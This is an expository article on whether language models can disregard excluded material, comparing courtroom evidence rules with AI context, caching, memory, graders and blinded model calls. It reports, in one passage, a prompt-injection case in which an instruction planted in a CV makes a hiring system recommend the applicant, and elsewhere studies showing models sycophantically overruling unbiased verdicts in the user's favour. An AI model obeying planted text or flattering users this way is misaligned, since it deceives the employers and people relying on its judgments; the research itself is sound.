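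Separation depends on what the decision would have been without the excluded material, and a fact-finder can be wrong about that even with good intentions. An operator can label a passage off limits, but *AgentSecBench* points out that the model still computes its next word from all the text it has. If the model then writes that it gave the passage no weight, that assurance is also computed from text that includes the passage.

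Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, consider strict noninterference too strong a target for systems built on language models, since any piece of the input may weakly affect any later piece of the output. They propose measuring how much influence gets through. So if a model has X in its context, the two sides of the equation will probably almost never be exactly equal, and evaluators have to decide how large a gap to tolerate. The two sides are equal if X cannot reach the model by any route.

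### How a model weighs earlier text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each one. As the model processes a token, it updates that token's state with information from earlier tokens, in a step called attention. It scores each earlier token, roughly by how useful that token seems at this point. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. The model blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these shares.

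The following example shows what this means for an excluded item, treating each document as a single token. The repair bill and the photographs each score 2, and the note about the fraud conviction, which the operator wants to exclude, scores 1. The two admitted items each contribute e², or about 7.39.

| What the operator does | Note's score | Note's contribution | Total | Note's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
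| Leaves the note in | 1 | 2.72 | 17.50 | 15.5% |
| Leaves it in and tells the model to ignore it | −1 | 0.37 | 15.15 | 2.4% |
| Removes it | none | 0 | 14.78 | 0% |

The instruction in this example cuts the note's share by more than four-fifths, but no finite score can make the share zero, because e raised to any power is positive. The example also assumes that the instruction lowers the score, which it may not do. The model processes the instruction as more text, so the instruction has no direct control over the scores. A real model also repeats this calculation many times in each layer, with different scores each time.

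The leftover share comes from the standard formula, which researchers can change. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) observes that because the shares must add up to one, a model has to give some attention to earlier text even when none of it is relevant. The paper proposes subtracting a small amount from each share and setting any negative result to zero. This may help with irrelevant text, but it seems less likely to help with a confession, which would score highly because it is informative.

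The 2.4% is not a reliable measure of the note's share of the decision. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that randomly shuffling a model's attention weights often barely changed its output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments, also from 2019, in which Serrano and Smith removed words from a model's input. Removing words with high attention often made little difference, while removing words with low attention sometimes changed the result completely. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased four small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, by 16–24% where they checked. Two of the models behaved no differently, one seemed to get slightly worse, and the fourth showed mixed effects that roughly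 cancelled out. A low attention weight on the excluded note is therefore weak evidence that the note did not matter, and a high weight does not prove that it did.

Štorek and colleagues measure influence more directly, by making small changes to the model's internal representation of a passage and calculating how much the model's output changes. In their example, an employer tells an AI system to recommend only candidates with at least five years' experience of Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, and his CV contains an instruction to recommend him anyway on a salary of $200,000, which the system follows. By their estimate, 82 bits of information flowed into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from everything else.

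### When later text has absorbed the excluded item

Removing the note reduces the attention it receives to zero, but the model may already have used it to process later text. If the note is on page two of the file and a witness statement is on page three, the model computes the states for page three while it can still attend to the note. It usually stores these states in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, distinguish two ways in which a deleted passage can affect an answer. The model can attend to the passage's own stored states, or to the states of later text that it processed while the passage was there. The second is similar to a judge reading the medical evidence differently after hearing testimony that she later excludes.

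Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested how much information these later states hold. Their models read a list of facts followed by updates. One list, for example, named the creator of a comic-book character and the creator's employer, and an update then named a different creator. The researchers hid the original record by setting its attention scores to minus infinity, which produces a share of exactly zero. They then asked who had employed the creator according to the earlier records, which depended on the hidden record. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, answered 82% of such questions correctly. When the researchers also made it recompute the later states with the record hidden, it answered only 45% correctly. The drop was 20 to 41 percentage points across the three models. Some answers were still correct after recomputation, perhaps because the right name usually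 appeared in the visible text.

Li and colleagues found the same problem with misleading passages. They chose questions that a model answered correctly from a long document but got wrong once they inserted a distracting passage. When they deleted only the passage's stored states, the model still got 329 of 822 questions wrong, and about half of those wrong answers relied on the deleted passage. Recomputing everything after the deleted passage removes its influence completely, but takes longer when a lot of text follows it.

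Most operators get this recomputation automatically. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its standard interface is stateless by default, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. If the software leaves out the note, the model processes the later pages without it. A provider can still reuse stored states, but exact reuse works only up to the point where the new text differs from the old. The danger is mainly to operators who edit a cache directly to save time. But resending the conversation does not change anything the model wrote while the note was there.

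### Six routes to the decision

Excluded material can reach a decision through text left in the context, the model's notes and summaries, stored memory, traces in the admitted record, the wording of the ruling, and the model's weights.

Text left in the context is the most obvious route, though it may be easy to overlook. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe systems in which one model grades an answer, another revises it, and the first grades it again. The earlier score can remain in the new request as a line of metadata, even though nobody decided that the grader should see it.

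Notes and summaries can also carry excluded material into later steps. Many AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps) use compaction when a long conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the software sends the model the whole conversation and asks for a summary, which then replaces the conversation in later steps. If a claims agent reads the note about the claimant's fraud conviction before compaction, its summary may say only that the claimant "seems unreliable". The conclusion drawn from the conviction would then remain in the new context, even though a search for the conviction itself would find nothing.

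*Keep Your Receipts*, a 2026 study, gives some idea of how often a summary remains after its support has been removed. An agent built a database of biomedical knowledge from research abstracts and recorded which abstracts supported each entry. The researchers then removed two sources and had the model rewrite the entries from what was left, to check whether the agent's records correctly showed which entries should survive. For summaries, the records were right only about a third of the time. According to the records, one summary had enough support without a retracted abstract, but the model did not reproduce it in any of five attempts. Nearly all the errors involved keeping an entry that should have been removed.

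The agent may also still have access to the original text. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reports that after compaction, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code receives a message telling it where to find the full transcript. This is sensible for an agent that has lost a detail it needs, but it would give an AI decision-maker access to the excluded material.

Some systems also save information between sessions, and deleting a record from this stored memory may leave copies elsewhere. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, secret codes belonging to invented users, built a summary of its memory, and deleted the original record of each code. When asked directly, the model gave the code in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and 64% in another. A matched version that had never received the codes produced none. The summary copied the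 records word for word, so the model only had to read the code there, and the result mostly shows that deleting a record does not necessarily delete the information in it. The model no longer recovered any codes when the researchers also removed every summary built from the deleted record, or rebuilt it from the remaining records. This required a complete list of which summaries came from which records, which a working system may not have.

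The admitted record may contain traces of the excluded item. A witness may date a conversation to "the day after he confessed", or an insurer's letter may reply to a statement that the operator has removed. Redaction, which removes excluded material from the text before the fact-finder gets it, can miss such remarks, as well as pieces that reveal the item only in combination. In another experiment by Saleh and colleagues, memory no longer contained the complete code, but its three parts and the rule for joining them remained in separate records. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. They never did so when one part was missing, but they still revealed the other parts.

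The equation for separation does not detect this kind of leak, because it takes the admitted record as given. If the record already reveals the confession, adding the confession itself may change nothing, and the two sides of the equation will then be equal. The operator has to check separately that the record does not reveal excluded material.

But finding a trace does not prove that it had an effect. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) searched the conversation that followed deleted answers for wording from those answers and found it in 24 of 96 histories. The assistant later disclosed the deleted information in one of those 24 histories and in 14 of the 72 without matching words. The difference could be chance, and the search could miss paraphrases and pick up coincidental matches of short numbers, but matching words did not explain the disclosures.

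**The wording of the ruling** can reveal what it excludes. If one model call rules on the file and writes "I have removed the claimant's 2014 fraud conviction" at the top, the ruling discloses the conviction to the call that decides the claim. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, asked six models to prepare documents for an outside reader. In one condition, the user requested an item and then withdrew it. About half of the finished texts mentioned the change, mostly in remarks before or after the document, and another model that saw only the finished text could identify the withdrawn item in about 13% of them. Deleting the sentence that described the edit reduced these identifications from 303 to 24 in a set of 1,239 texts.

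A vaguer ruling reveals less about the excluded material, but it still reveals something. "I have removed a criminal record" identifies the kind of item, and "I have removed one document" indicates that there was something to remove. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of how information moves through AI agents, even the fact that a security policy blocked an action can disclose something about a secret. A model deciding an insurance claim might reasonably infer that a removed document was bad for the claimant. To close this route completely, the operator would have to send the deciding call the same wording whether or not the ruling had excluded anything.

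Finally, the model's weights may encode the excluded fact, for instance because the training data included news reports of the case. Removing text from the context does not change the weights.

### The absent jury and the judge sitting alone

A fresh model call that receives only the admitted record is like a jury kept out of the admissibility hearing. A model that excludes material and then decides with that material still in its context is like a judge sitting alone. Hong Kong's alternative procedure also corresponds to using a single context for both the ruling and the decision.

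Jurors notice that they have been sent out and may guess why, whereas an operator can leave any mention of the hearing out of a fresh deciding call's input. But the judge and jurors are different people, while the ruling and deciding calls may run on the same weights. If they do, anything learned in training is available to both.

Courts and AI systems differ most in what can be done once the fact-finder has seen the material. A court cannot make a judge forget it. The court can only find another judge, who may see the case differently for reasons unrelated to the excluded evidence. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be called again without the information. They gave each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, a tool for sending a question to a fresh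 copy of itself. If the question omits a job applicant's race and gender, those details have zero effect on the copy's answer "by construction".

This works only if the details appear nowhere in the copy's context. Christian and Mazor also tried putting a redacted version of the question after the original and telling the model to consider only the redacted one. Its answers were then further from those of a copy that had never seen the details than if they had done nothing.

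Excluded material can also reach the decision if the model that makes the final call has seen it. In another of their experiments, models judged a dispute between the user and someone else, such as an argument between flatmates about the washing-up. Each model first received the verdict of a copy that did not know which party was the user, and could then accept or overrule it. Qwen accepted the verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, and in most conditions both accepted it more often when it favoured the user. The copy was in the position of a jury, but the model that made the final decision knew who the user was, so the arrangement was closer to a judge deciding the case with an advisory jury.

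## Telling a model to disregard material in front of it

If an operator leaves excluded material in the context and tells the model to disregard it, the model has to ignore something it has already read, which the judges in most of Wistrich and colleagues' experiments could not do. No published experiment appears to have given a model the kind of evidence that courts exclude, such as a confession or an old conviction, told it that the item is inadmissible, and compared its verdicts with those it reaches without the item. The nearest tests use the scores and labels that model graders come across in their ordinary work.

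### Earlier scores in a grader's context

Kapetanovic and colleagues, of the messaging company Infobip, had eight model graders score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. GPT-5.2 had written them to be "competent but not exceptional".

In some runs, the grader's context contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In others, it also contained a few lines of background data with the attempt number and the score the previous attempt had supposedly received. That score was a random number below 4, because a text that passed would not be graded again in the kind of system the researchers had in mind. The graders were not told that the score was unrelated to the text's quality. In a third set of runs, the only background data was that the text was a revision.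 With 100 runs for each combination of grader, text, condition and randomness setting, there were 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score.

The table compares the runs that included an earlier score with the runs that had no background data.

| Model grader | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
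| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores, and the change for Llama 3.1 8B is too small to distinguish from zero. The pass rates of the last two models may not have changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, but the drop varied widely between texts, and its average drop could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of a point to more than a full point. A small change in score can still matter if many texts are near the pass mark. Gemma 2 9B's average score hardly changed, but its pass rate fell further than that of DeepSeek-R1, whose average dropped almost four times as much. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 of a point on average, while scores for the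 other kinds of text fell by about 0.3.

To find out what the graders were reacting to, the researchers examined how GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing. Without background data, the probability that its score would begin with a 5 was 93%. With an earlier score in the context, that probability fell to almost zero, and the score began with a 4 instead. It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. By contrast, the judges who saw a settlement demand awarded less after a low demand and more after a high one. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted mainly to being told that the text had failed before. But the experiment could not separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number next to it. Only one of the three other models that the researchers examined this way showed even part of the pattern.

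These graders weren't told to disregard the earlier score, and it isn't obviously unreasonable to mark a text down because a previous grader failed it. The main experiment therefore shows how much such material affects graders who are free to consider it.

### What the warning did

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1 alone. In the first, a disregard instruction, they told the grader that prior scores, attempt numbers and revision data "MUST NOT influence your judgment". In the second, they told it to reason step by step, assessing each criterion separately with evidence from the text before giving a score. They first tested both remedies on a single summary.

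| Added instruction | Average score without background data | Average score with an earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Disregard | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |
| Reason step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

The disregard instruction changed how the grader behaved but did not reduce the leak. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave this summary about 0.27 points more for each extra point in the earlier score. With it, the grade depended only on whether there was an earlier score, not on its value. An operator who tested the instruction by replacing a low earlier score with a higher one would see no difference and might conclude that the instruction had worked.

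The instruction also raised the grader's average score for the summary on its own, from 4.245 to 4.500. With an earlier score present, the instructed grader averaged 4.043. An operator who adopts the instruction will presumably use it on every text, so a text with an earlier score will lose 0.457 compared with the same text without one. Comparing 4.043 with the uninstructed grader's 4.245 is another way to misread the result, because the gap of only 0.2 makes it look as if the instruction removed half of the leak.

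Step-by-step reasoning increased the leak by almost half. A longer analysis may give the grader more chances to find faults that would justify a lower score, but the experiment did not test this.

The disregard instruction worked better on data from a real system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model had classified about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 classified the samples again, with or without a wrong label in its context.

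For the 219 samples that the older model had labeled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random to show GPT-4.1. With no earlier label, GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these samples correctly. With the wrong label shown, it switched to that label in 17 of those 167 cases (10.18%), and its accuracy on all 219 samples fell from 76% to 68%. For the other 222 samples, the wrong label was the older model's actual mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when the label was hidden and 11.3% when it was shown.

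With the disregard instruction, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the first group was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. It switched to the wrong label in 7 of the 163 cases it otherwise got right (4.29%). On the second group, seeing the mistake still reduced the correction rate, from 29.7% to 22.5%, but by less than without the instruction. Step-by-step reasoning again did worse, with GPT-4.1 switching to the wrong label in 13.4% of the cases it otherwise got right. Even when it saw no label, its accuracy was lower than with no added instruction.

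This is the best result for a disregard instruction in the study, although it falls short of separation. Accuracy stayed the same only because as many judgments became right as became wrong. With so few samples, the true effect on accuracy could be a loss of up to five percentage points.

Kapetanovic and colleagues do not explain why the instruction helped with labels and not with scores. Scores may be easier to sway because a decent summary could reasonably get anything from 3.5 to 4.5, whereas a message either breaks a rule or doesn't. Wistrich and colleagues' judges also did better when deciding whether an officer had good grounds for a search than when deciding how much an injury was worth. But the contrast between labels and scores comes from one summary and one company's data, on one model. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the irrelevant data out where the system allows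 it, and do not recommend either instruction for general use.

Other tests of instructions have had similarly mixed results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring on a number despite an instruction to ignore it, and a study of price negotiations that found less anchoring in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a survey of six biases by Sumita and colleagues, who found that making models aware of a bias was an effective remedy. But Christian and Mazor's instruction to consider only the redacted version of a question made the answers worse.

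In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models reported how unpleasant a task was, and their reports became more favourable when they had a tool whose description contained language about strain. When the researchers told the models to treat this language as cosmetic, Gemini's and Grok's reports still shifted by about as much as before. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, rather like the judges who wrote on their questionnaires that they would withdraw from the case.

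### Models as mock jurors

Researchers have had models act as jurors several times, but with evidence that the jurors were free to use. In the study closest to a disputed confession, *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) recruited hundreds of people to rate how incriminating several pieces of evidence were, on a ten-point scale, in scenarios involving redacted confessions. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 rate the evidence as jurors with the same demographic profiles. On average, Claude's ratings were 2.34 points lower than people's, and Gemini's were 0.81 points higher.

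The court in these scenarios had admitted the confessions, so the ratings don't show whether a model can disregard one. They do show a problem for any such test. If a model gives a confession little weight even when it is admissible, excluding it will barely change the model's verdicts, and researchers could mistake this for obedience to the instruction.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and how long the complainant had waited to report. They expected the models to be more consistent than human jurors and to show no explicit bias, though perhaps some implicit bias. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) instructed its simulated jurors to judge "from the provided materials only".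 That instruction tells a model not to use anything outside the file, but it doesn't tell the model to disregard an excluded confession, which would be in the file.

One small study touches on the kind of information that affected judges most strongly in Wistrich and colleagues' sexual assault case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) asked five models to rate the moral character of a woman whom a man had assaulted at a party. In one scenario, she had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop. Two versions of ChatGPT 5 gave her an average of 9 out of 9 whether or not she had first consented, whereas people in an earlier experiment rated her lower if she had. This is mildly encouraging, but a character rating is not a verdict, scores at the top of the scale could hide a difference, and the other three models gave no usable rating for at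 least one of the scenarios.

### Models that were not swayed

Two studies in which models played judges had more favourable results. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 U.S. federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a general whom a war crimes tribunal had convicted of aiding atrocities. The legal question was whether a conviction required that he had directed his support specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others one that favoured reversing it. The experiment also varied the defendant, who either deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

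The defendant's attitude was irrelevant to the legal question, but the human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions, and none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no significant effect of sympathy. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, even for the sympathetic defendant. Law students had decided the case much as GPT-4o did, so Posner and Saran doubt that these results make it a better judge than the professionals.

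Posner and Saran first posted these results in January 2025. When they later repeated the experiment with newer models, the result held less well. GPT-4o could not take in the whole file, so the researchers had given it summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment. No model that received such summaries showed a sympathy effect. Of eight runs on models that could read the full documents, three showed the same kind of sympathy effect as the human judges and one showed the reverse. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising had removed the subtle details that made a defendant sympathetic. But by their own account those details were only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o had received word for word, so it seems at least as likely that the models differ.

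The other study, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by having them write rulings in 120 U.S. Supreme Court cases. Each file contained a correct record of the case and excerpts from both sides' arguments. The researchers planted an error in one side's excerpts, usually about what the lower court had decided. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%, repeated the error as fact, and three of the models wrote 81 of those. The true rate may be lower, because people who reread 15 of the rulings flagged by the automated scoring confirmed only five. Spelling out a judge's duties in the instructions hardly affected how often models adopted the error, but it raised the share of rulings that openly corrected it from 9% to 25%.

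Neither study shows that a model can disregard a true confession. Nobody told the models to disregard anything specific, and in both tasks a model that was only trying to get the right answer would also have done what the rules required. Remorse has little to do with what the law says about aiding a crime, and the correct record contradicted the lawyer's error. The cases were also real, so the models may have remembered what the lower court decided. A true confession, by contrast, helps answer the question the fact-finder has to decide, and the rest of the file may well support it. The students in the wiretap experiment were not influenced by a recording that nobody could make out, but many of them still convicted on one that was clear and illegal.

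Xie and colleagues also counted an error only if the ruling stated it. That is a sensible way to measure whether a model has accepted a false fact, but it would miss cases where excluded material changes how a fact-finder interprets the admitted evidence.

### What makes a leak more likely

Researchers first studied this problem as distraction, and by 2023 they had found that irrelevant sentences could change a model's answer to a simple question. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reproduces an example in which models gave different answers about where the Californian politician Sam Liccardo was born after reading irrelevant facts about Sunnyvale or Saratoga. Current models are much more capable, and excluded evidence is a different problem because it is usually relevant.

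In some results, models find relevant material harder to ignore than irrelevant material, but the pattern isn't reliable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving an author's ethnicity hardly affected which of two answers a grader preferred, while some other labels had large effects. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared informative statements, such as a survey finding that people would rather save one group than another, with irrelevant text in the same form. The informative version usually influenced models more, but when Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning first, the irrelevant text had the larger effect. The effect may depend on whether the material looks relevant. Kapetanovic and colleagues' random scores contained no information about the texts, but a grader could not have detected this.

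Authority has a clearer effect, at least on graders. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of answers labelled with their supposed authors. Swapping the labels "human" and "unknown" shifted 7% of its verdicts towards the answer labelled "human", and swapping "expert" and "unknown" shifted 18% towards the one labelled "expert". Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a larger effect from work by Germani and Spitale, in which agreement with the same text fell from 95% to 15% when the researchers named a different source. Liu's results are an exception. Changing an expert witness's affiliation from Ohio State to Yale changed models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence by at most 0.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 for people.

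An official record can even lead a grader to overlook evidence in front of it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had graders check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The graders could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In 24 cases the cited standard was out of date, but the researchers had deleted its replacement from an official-looking record, so the record listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each grader caught.

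| Model grader | Without the record | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The wording around the record made a large difference. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not help. But when Shah and colleagues presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tool, or warned that the record was incomplete, the first three graders caught most of the errors they had been missing, although Claude's improvement could be chance. Gemma caught at most 5 of the 13 it had missed. The false alarms that the graders had raised without the record also came back, as one would expect if they were giving the record less weight. This is probably the best evidence that wording can bring a model's decisions close to those it would have made without the material.

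These words worked by giving the graders a reason to doubt the record. Mock jurors also disregard evidence more readily when the judge calls it unreliable than when the judge says the police obtained it illegally. When a court excludes a true confession because threats produced it, an operator can't honestly tell the model that the confession is unreliable. Saying so anyway might let the confession influence the decision in a new way, because a model that believes the police extracted a false confession may also start to doubt their other evidence.

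The role that the instructions assign can also matter. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the human judges by telling it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. Sympathy still had no significant effect, although GPT-4o stopped following the precedent. But when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character affected its answers about as strongly as it had affected the judges. An operator who had tested the model only as a judge would not have seen this effect.

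Training a model to resist malicious instructions may do little to help it disregard prejudicial material. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) points out that such training teaches a model to reject commands that conflict with its instructions, but that ordinary content can influence a decision without commanding anything. A confession in a case file, for example, could sway the model toward conviction without telling it to convict.

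Little is known about where a disregard instruction should go. There is some reason to put it before the excluded item, because an instruction at the end of the file comes too late to affect how the model processes the earlier pages, but none of the experiments above tested this. Xie and colleagues varied the order of the material itself, in a simulation of how a scientific conference chooses papers, and found no clear effect.

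In the main version of that simulation, a model acting as chair read a paper and four reviews of it, then decided whether to accept the paper. Three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, and one detailed review supported it. The models sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases. They would have gone against the real decision in 31% of cases after reading only the paper, so the reviews seem to have raised that rate by about 17 percentage points. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made little difference.

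When the researchers told the models to decide independently and not just count votes, the models sided with the vague majority in only 28% of cases, slightly less often than they would have based on the paper alone. On average, the instruction removed the majority's influence. But it also reduced the models' agreement with majorities whose reviews were detailed and matched the real decision, from 99% to 91%. A chair is supposed to use reviews, so the models only had to weigh them properly, which is easier than deciding as if they had never read them.

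Models differ so much that a result for one is a poor guide to another. Without the added instruction, GLM-5.3 followed the vague majority in 71% of cases, despite ranking third of the eight models on an index of general capability. That is 47 percentage points more than its reading of the paper alone would explain. Claude Opus 5, which ranked first, followed the majority in 20% of cases, no more often than if it had never seen the reviews. Size does not predict the result either. Among Kapetanovic and colleagues' three Llama models, the earlier scores clearly affected the smallest but not the middle one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the most capable graders they tested, had the largest shift.

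## Ruling in one model call and deciding in another

An operator can keep excluded material out of the deciding call instead of relying on the wording of an instruction. Christian and Mazor compared the two approaches on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a person's race and gender, which are easy to name and remove.

### Instructions compared with true blinding

The experiment used 65 scenarios in which someone has to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and "yes" always favoured the person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races, for 520 prompts in total. Another version left out race and gender and called the person "they", to show what the model decides when it actually doesn't have that information.

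Christian and Mazor measured each answer by subtracting the model's logit for "no" from its logit for "yes". Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. Each one-logit increase in this difference multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.72. The table shows how far, on average, the answers with race and gender in the context were from the blind answers.

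| What the model was told | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, placed after the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

An upward shift of 3.85 logits multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 47. That would raise the blind model's probability of "yes" from 50% to 98%, but would barely change a probability that was already 99.9%, so these averages don't show how many decisions changed.

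Every instruction moved both models further from their blind answers. Some of the added distance probably comes from the instruction itself, because the blind baseline was a single plain version of each scenario. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a disregard instruction could raise a grader's scores even when there was nothing to disregard.

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people after all three plain instructions. When the redacted copy was in the same context, Christian and Mazor no longer detected an overall effect of race or gender. An auditor who compared only the average answers for each group would have approved of this method, even though GPT-4.1's individual answers were almost twice as far from the blind ones as with no instruction. They were also more favourable on average. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1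 at first slightly favoured men of all four races, by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing, it favoured women by 1.95.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only a correctly redacted scenario. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the blind answers than they had been under any instruction, and no longer significantly favoured or disfavoured any group.

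The results were less reassuring in disputes like the flatmates' argument about the washing-up. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when the position was the user's. Telling it not to favour the user made it biased against the user by 5.94 logits. It accepted 83% of a blind copy's verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not. The remaining bias was much smaller than with instructions alone, but still significant.

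Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, because it had seen an unbiased answer and overruled it. But it may not have done so knowingly, since the user's identity was still in its context and could have made the user's arguments seem better, much as excluded testimony can make a judge see a bruise differently. Either way, an operator can avoid the problem by making the blind call's answer final.

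### A settlement offer in an arbitration

In the full procedure, one model call rules on the disputed item, a redactor prepares the admitted record, the record is checked for traces of excluded material, and a fresh call decides the case. An invented arbitration illustrates each step.

A roofing company claims $80,000 from a hotel for a new roof. The hotel refuses to pay because the roof leaks. In March, the hotel's manager sent a confidential letter offering $55,000 to settle. The companies have agreed that settlement offers must not influence the arbitration. In June, the manager wrote again: "We were ready to pay most of this in March, and you still haven't sent anyone to look at the leak over the ballroom." The roofer's accounts also contain the line "write off $25,000 if March terms accepted".

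The first call receives the March letter, the agreement and both sides' arguments about whether the letter counts as a settlement offer. It doesn't need the engineers' reports on the roof, and leaving them out reduces the danger that Grimaud saw in *DeClercq*, where the judge's view of guilt could affect the ruling on admissibility. The model rules that the letter is inadmissible and specifies that the decision must not rest on the fact that the hotel offered $55,000 in March. The software stores the ruling and its reasons for the parties and for any appeal. None of this text goes to the deciding call.

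A second call handles the redaction. It receives the whole file and the excluded fact, and lists the passages that reveal that fact. Deleting the letter is easy. The June email is harder, because its first half reveals that there was an offer and its second half is proper evidence that the roofer ignored a complaint. The redactor should cut only the first half. It should also cut the line in the accounts, because a reader could work out the excluded fact by subtracting $25,000 from $80,000.

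Ordinary software can then make the cuts, so the redactor cannot rewrite the evidence. If a shortened email would mislead, the parties can agree on a neutral sentence to replace it, such as "On 14 June the hotel complained that nobody had inspected the leak."

Two model calls check the redacted file. The first is given the offer and searches the file for references to it. The second is given only the file and guesses whether the hotel made an offer, and for how much. The first should be better at finding obscure allusions, while the second tests what a fresh reader could work out. A correct guess that there was some offer proves little, because parties to payment disputes often make offers, but a guess of $55,000 would be a reason to send the file back to the redactor.

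Software puts the approved record into a new model call that makes the decision, with the same instructions in every case. This call has no saved memory and no tool that can open the original file. If the model can request documents, it must get the same reply for an excluded letter as for one that never existed. The letter can then affect the decision only through traces that the redactor and the check both missed.

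An ordinary AI agent is unlikely to work this way by default. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it examined, which ran one tool after another in the same context. Such an agent could carry out all four steps and still have the March letter in its context when it decides the case. The paper suggests running each task in a fresh context that contains only the data the task requires.

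### What redaction misses

Christian and Mazor also let the models write the redacted question themselves. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these questions, but it left in gendered pronouns 33% of the time when told to ignore race and gender, and 18% of the time when asked to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them. For Qwen, the figures were 78% and 65%. The models also sometimes omitted the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

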